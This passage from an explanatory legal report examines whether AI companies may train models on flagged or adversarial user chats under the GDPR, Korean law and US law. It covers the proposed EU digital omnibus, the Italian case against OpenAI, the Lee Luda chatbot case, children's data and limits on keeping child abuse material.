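The third test weighs the company's interest against the user's, and the result depends largely on what the user could reasonably expect. The EDPB warns that mentioning a use in a privacy policy isn't enough to show that people expect it. A person who has turned off training has even less reason to expect their conversations to be used for it. But most people who attack a system would expect its owner to study the attack, and a better classifier could protect people like the ex-partner.

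The kind of model also affects the balance, because a chatbot might repeat parts of the chat to a stranger, while a classifier is unlikely to reveal it to anyone. The EDPB also cites a 2023 judgment in which the EU's highest court doubted that "product improvement" could justify Meta's large-scale use of personal data, particularly when the user was a child. On these facts, a company could make a reasonable case for training a classifier on a cleaned-up version of the chat. It would have much more trouble justifying using the full transcript to improve a general chatbot after the user had opted out.

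A company must also respect purpose limitation, which requires it to collect data for specific purposes and not reuse the data for incompatible ones. A company that keeps a chat to investigate an account can't assume that it may also train a model on that chat. The EDPB expects companies to give regulators some detail, such as the type of model and what it will do, so "improving our services" would probably be too vague.

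### Health, sex life and criminal offences

The GDPR gives stronger protection to special categories of data, including information about a person's health, sex life, religion and political opinions. A company that relies on a legitimate interest to use such data must also meet one of a short list of exceptions, such as having the person's explicit consent.

Flagged chats are especially likely to contain this kind of information, because moderation systems screen for self-harm and sexual content. The flag itself could also be sensitive, since a record linking an account to the label "self-harm" may reveal something about the user's health even after the company deletes the chat.

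Under the Meta judgment, the ban also applies to an entire collection of data gathered in bulk if it contains even one sensitive item that the company can't separate from the rest, unless an exception covers it. Developers therefore have a legal reason to sort flagged chats before training on them.

The EDPB notes that a separate rule gives additional protection to data about criminal offences. That rule might cover the example conversation, in which the user tries to commit a crime. A safety flag can therefore make a chat both more useful for preventing harm and harder to use lawfully.

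### Objection, erasure and memorisation

When a company relies on legitimate interest, people can object for reasons specific to their situation. The company must then stop using their data unless it can show compelling grounds that override their interests. Anthropic promises to apply this standard to objections about training data where the law gives people the right to object.

The GDPR therefore allows for concerns about attackers, but the company must prove that those concerns justify refusing a user's objection. A provider might be able to refuse an objection from someone whose chat contains a new and dangerous attack, but it would struggle to justify refusing one from someone whose chat about poetry its classifier had flagged by mistake. The EDPB recommends offering an unconditional opt-out before training begins, which the law does not always require.

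People can also ask a company to erase their data. Before training, this means finding the person's chats and deleting them from the dataset. De-linking chats from accounts makes them hard to find, but a company that can reconnect them, as Anthropic can with flagged chats, can't claim they are anonymous. The EDPB suggests leaving a reasonable time between collecting data and training on it so that people can exercise their rights while erasure is still simple.

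Deleting a chat after a model has trained on it doesn't undo the changes to the model's weights. ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* calls the right to object "largely theoretical" at that point, because there is no obvious way to remove one person's contribution. A company could retrain the model from scratch without the chat, at great expense. It could also try to make the model unlearn certain details, or block the model from outputting them, though blocking may leave them in the weights. The EDPB suggests letting people report personal details that a model repeats, so that the company can reproduce the problem and test ways to fix it.

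How much the GDPR applies to the finished model depends on what the model has memorised. The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance of someone obtaining personal data about people in its training data, deliberately or by accident. Companies can't assume that rare details are safe, because in 2021 Carlini and colleagues extracted names, phone numbers and email addresses from GPT-2, including some text that had appeared in only one training document.

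Masking the user's messages lowers this risk, but a chatbot often repeats the user's details in its replies. If the second reply in the example named an email address while declining to help with it, training on that reply would teach the chatbot to produce the address. The same refusal could be an excellent safety example if the address were removed.

OpenAI (2025) says that, as of August 2025, it separates ChatGPT conversations from accounts before training and uses a model called Privacy Filter to mask personal details in training data. Anthropic removes repeated passages from its pretraining data, which it says can make a model less likely to reproduce them. These measures reduce the privacy risk, but a chat that describes an unusual job, illness or family dispute can identify someone even without a name or address.

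The consequences of unlawful training also depend on whether the model retains personal data. If it does, the original breach may affect whether the company can lawfully use the model, and regulators decide this case by case. Another company that wants to deploy the model should check how its developer obtained the data. If the developer can show that the model is anonymous, the EDPB says the GDPR shouldn't apply to running it, although regulators can still punish the original breach. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to prevent memorisation and document their tests for it.

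### The digital omnibus

These rules may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of amendments to EU digital law, the digital omnibus, which would name AI training in the GDPR as a possible legitimate interest. The member states opposed this in an April 2026 draft, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, but by October 21 they had agreed on a negotiating position that includes the provision.

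The table compares the original proposal with the position described in *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026). Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development* and White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* describe the original proposal.

| | Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Member states' position, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training without consent | Allowed as a legitimate interest if necessary and balanced | Allowed as a legitimate interest |
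| Objecting | Unconditional right | The existing right, which a company can override on compelling grounds |
| Sensitive data | Allowed if the company can't feasibly remove it | Allowed only as an incidental leftover, which the company must delete if it finds it |
| Definition of personal data | Narrower | Unchanged, but data without names may not count as personal for a recipient who can't identify anyone |

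If removing sensitive data is technically impossible, the member states' version requires the company to keep the data out of the model's output and away from third parties.

The rule on objections matters most for adversarial chats. The Commission's version would let attackers keep their chats out of training simply by objecting. The member states' version would let a company refuse the objection if it had a compelling safety reason, but the same rule would apply to everyone else who objects.

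The exception for sensitive data may be of little use for flagged chats. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reports that a May 2026 draft of the exception excluded data collected through prompts, which would cover most of what a user types. Cornelißen mentions no such exclusion in the October version, but describes an exception limited to sensitive data that a company did not set out to collect. A developer that selects chats because a classifier flagged them for self-harm would struggle to call the health information in them incidental.

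People disagree about how much the change would weaken users' rights. The privacy campaign group noyb argues in its statement *AI* (2026) that AI companies' commercial interests would generally override people's rights. It adds that the promised safeguards would apply anyway, so including them in the text changes nothing. Cornelißen points out that companies already rely on legitimate interest for training, though the legality of this is disputed, and says they would still have to weigh their interests against people's. The three-part analysis of the example conversation would mostly still apply if Cornelißen is right, but the third test would usually favour the company if noyb is right.

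Some governments share part of noyb's concern. Spain wanted to keep requiring companies to justify their use of real data, according to Ströbele Romero (2026) in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*. Of the two members of the European Parliament in charge of the file, Marina Kaljurand rejects any compromise on data protection and Aura Salla wants deregulation. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Parliament is expected to settle its position in February 2027. Negotiations between the institutions begin only after that, so the existing GDPR rules still apply.

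### The Italian case against OpenAI

The best-known European case about training a chatbot on personal data ended without settling whether the training was lawful. In November 2024, Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) reports that the regulator found the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis. The Garante also found that OpenAI had not told users enough about what it was doing.

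A court in Rome annulled the fine on March 18, 2026. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M GDPR fine and it wasn't even close* attributes the ruling almost entirely to a procedural point. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, a company with its main EU office in one country deals mainly with that country's regulator. OpenAI had no EU office when it launched ChatGPT in 2022, but it later established one in Ireland, and the court held that the Garante had then lost the power to decide the case. The court relied on an earlier EDPB opinion. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* says this opinion allows a company to benefit from the rule even if it sets up its office during the proceedings.

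The ruling therefore doesn't mean that OpenAI's training complied with the GDPR. An article from the Cross-Border Data Forum questions the size of the fine but calls the findings behind it difficult to contest. Christakis and Monga also reject the court's reasoning on jurisdiction. In *Establish, Then Escape*, they warn of an enforcement gap while a company is launching a product, and suggest that the issue may need to go to the EU's highest court.

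### Private chats and the chatbot Lee Luda

A South Korean court has ruled directly on whether a company could use private conversations to build a chatbot. Scatter Lab, a company in Seoul, ran apps that analyzed users' relationships based on chats they submitted from KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging service. It used those chats to develop Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a young woman, released in December 2020. Scatter Lab withdrew the chatbot within weeks, after it made hateful remarks about minorities and people raised privacy concerns.

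The conversations came from around 600,000 users and contained roughly 9.4 billion lines. Besides learning general patterns from them, Lee Luda took many of its replies from a database of sentences real people had written, so it could repeat someone's private message to strangers word for word.

On April 28, 2021, South Korea's privacy regulator announced penalties totalling 103.3 million won (about $92,900) against the developer of the chatbot Iruda, after finding eight violations. Jo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* describes this as the country's first sanction against an AI company for indiscriminate use of personal information. Users had accepted a privacy policy that mentioned developing new services, but the regulator didn't consider this enough to inform them that their private chats would be used to help build a chatbot.

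People whose data the company had used also sued. On June 12, 2025, the Seoul Eastern District Court found that Scatter Lab had not obtained clear and meaningful consent, according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*. The court rejected the company's arguments that it had sufficiently pseudonymised the data by removing identifying details, and that the training was scientific research that didn't require consent.

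The court awarded each affected plaintiff between 100,000 won ($73) and 400,000 won (Lee, 2025, *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*). If all 600,000 users had received the minimum, the total would have been 60 billion won, about 580 times the regulator's penalty. Scatter Lab appealed in July 2025, and Hogan Lovells lists the judgment as effective but under appeal.

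Korean law differs from the GDPR, but the case is still relevant to flagged chats. If a general reference to new services doesn't amount to consent for a chatbot, a general reference to safety may not cover every model that a safety team could build. Companies that describe product development as research may also have that defence rejected. A classifier that prevents serious harm has a better claim to public benefit than a companion chatbot, but calling the work research would not by itself make it lawful.

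The Scatter Lab case most closely parallels conversations in which users share messages that someone else wrote. Someone who gave Scatter Lab a chat with a partner also handed over the partner's words, just as a victim of abuse does when pasting a partner's threats into a chatbot. The parallel is weaker for messages that users write to the chatbot themselves, since those users at least know that the company receives them.

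### The United States

The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law, and Stanford HAI describes the protections for chatbot users as a patchwork of state laws. The main federal regulator is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against companies that deceive consumers or treat them unfairly.

In February 2024, the FTC warned in non-binding guidance that a company may be breaking the law if it starts using people's data for AI training and discloses this only through a quiet, retroactive change to its terms. By contrast, Anthropic announced its 2025 change to its training policy and asked existing users to choose. Its 2026 change to the wording on flagged content is closer to what the FTC described, since Anthropic left it out of its summary for users. Whether that would count as unfair or deceptive would depend on details such as whether the company applied the new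 wording to older chats.

The FTC has also made companies delete models. In a 2021 settlement, the photo app company Everalbum agreed to delete facial recognition models and algorithms developed with users' photos. The FTC had accused it of misleading users about facial recognition and of keeping photos from deactivated accounts. Deleting a leading chatbot would cost a developer far more than deleting a small safety classifier. A developer that is unsure whether it may use certain flagged chats therefore has a practical reason to keep them out of its main model.

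Stanford HAI calls the California Consumer Privacy Act the most comprehensive privacy law in the United States. The act lets people ask a company to delete their data, but the company can refuse if it reasonably needs the data for security and uses it proportionately. That exception could more easily cover investigating the example conversation, and perhaps training a classifier on it, than using it for general training. The law's opt-out covers selling and sharing data, so it doesn't give users a general right to stop a company from training its own models on their chats.

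An amendment to California's privacy law, in effect since 2025, clarifies that personal information can exist inside an AI system that can output it. A company therefore can't avoid the law's requirements merely by arguing that its model stores numbers rather than text. Since July 2026, Connecticut has required companies covered by its privacy law to disclose whether they use personal data to train large language models. Neither state bans companies from training on flagged conversations.

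### Children's chats

Arguments based on consent are weaker when the user is a child, since children generally can't consent for themselves. US federal law requires online services to get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting personal data from a child under 13, if the service is aimed at children or its operator knows the child's age. In the EU, each country sets an age between 13 and 16 at which children can consent to online services on their own.

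The FTC has enforced US children's privacy rules in cases involving algorithms. In 2022, the company formerly known as Weight Watchers agreed to pay $1.5 million and destroy any algorithms derived from data that its weight-loss app had illegally collected from children. In 2023, Amazon agreed to pay $25 million after the FTC and the Justice Department accused it of keeping children's Alexa voice recordings indefinitely and undermining parents' deletion requests. Amazon had said the recordings helped improve its speech recognition. In its 2025 revision of the children's privacy rule, the FTC explained that a company needs separate parental consent before giving a child's data to another company for AI training.

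Stanford HAI found in 2025 that most of the six developers it studied did not take steps to remove children's chats from training data. Google said it would train on teenagers' data if they opted in. Anthropic did not allow users under 18 but did not require proof of age at the time, so its training data could still have included children's chats.

Removing children's chats is difficult because the company has to work out which users are children. Asking everyone for identification would collect more sensitive data, while guessing from the text would misclassify some adults. For training a general chatbot, wrongly removing some adults' chats does little harm. Deciding whether to remove children's chats is harder when training a classifier to detect adults who try to groom children, because the classifier has to recognise how children write. Synthetic examples would avoid using a real child's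 chat, but developers would still have to check that the examples were realistic.

### Material that companies may not keep

A developer can usually keep harmful text to train a classifier, but it can't keep images of child sexual abuse for that purpose. Knowingly possessing such images is a crime under US federal law, which has no general exception for AI development. An online service that finds them must report them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children and preserve the reported material for a year. It may keep the material longer to help prevent child sexual exploitation, but this doesn't give it general permission to train models on the material.

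Companies mostly detect known child abuse images without keeping copies, by comparing a digital fingerprint of each uploaded image with fingerprints supplied by child protection organisations. Stanford researchers used this approach in 2023 to find about 1,000 confirmed abuse images through links in LAION-5B, a public dataset that developers had used to train image generators. Fingerprints can't identify entirely new images. Detecting those requires a classifier, and someone with legal authority has to handle the material needed to build or test it.

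The US federal definition of child sexual abuse material covers visual depictions, so a written request or story generally falls outside it, although obscenity law may still apply. Some countries, including Canada, also prohibit certain written material. A company that operates worldwide can't assume that a flagged roleplay is legal to keep everywhere just because it contains no images.

The same laws restrict red-teaming. A tester who gets a model to produce an abuse image may have committed a crime. In November 2025, the UK government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can produce this material. The amendment would not make users' illegal images available for ordinary training.

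The EU restricts the AI systems themselves. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* reports that the 2026 changes to the AI Act expanded the restrictions on AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Lewis Silkin's *The latest on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that, during the negotiations, both the member states and Parliament wanted to exempt systems with effective safeguards against creating such material. But it is hard to show that a safeguard is effective without trying to defeat it, and developers can't safely do that unless the law protects the people running the test.
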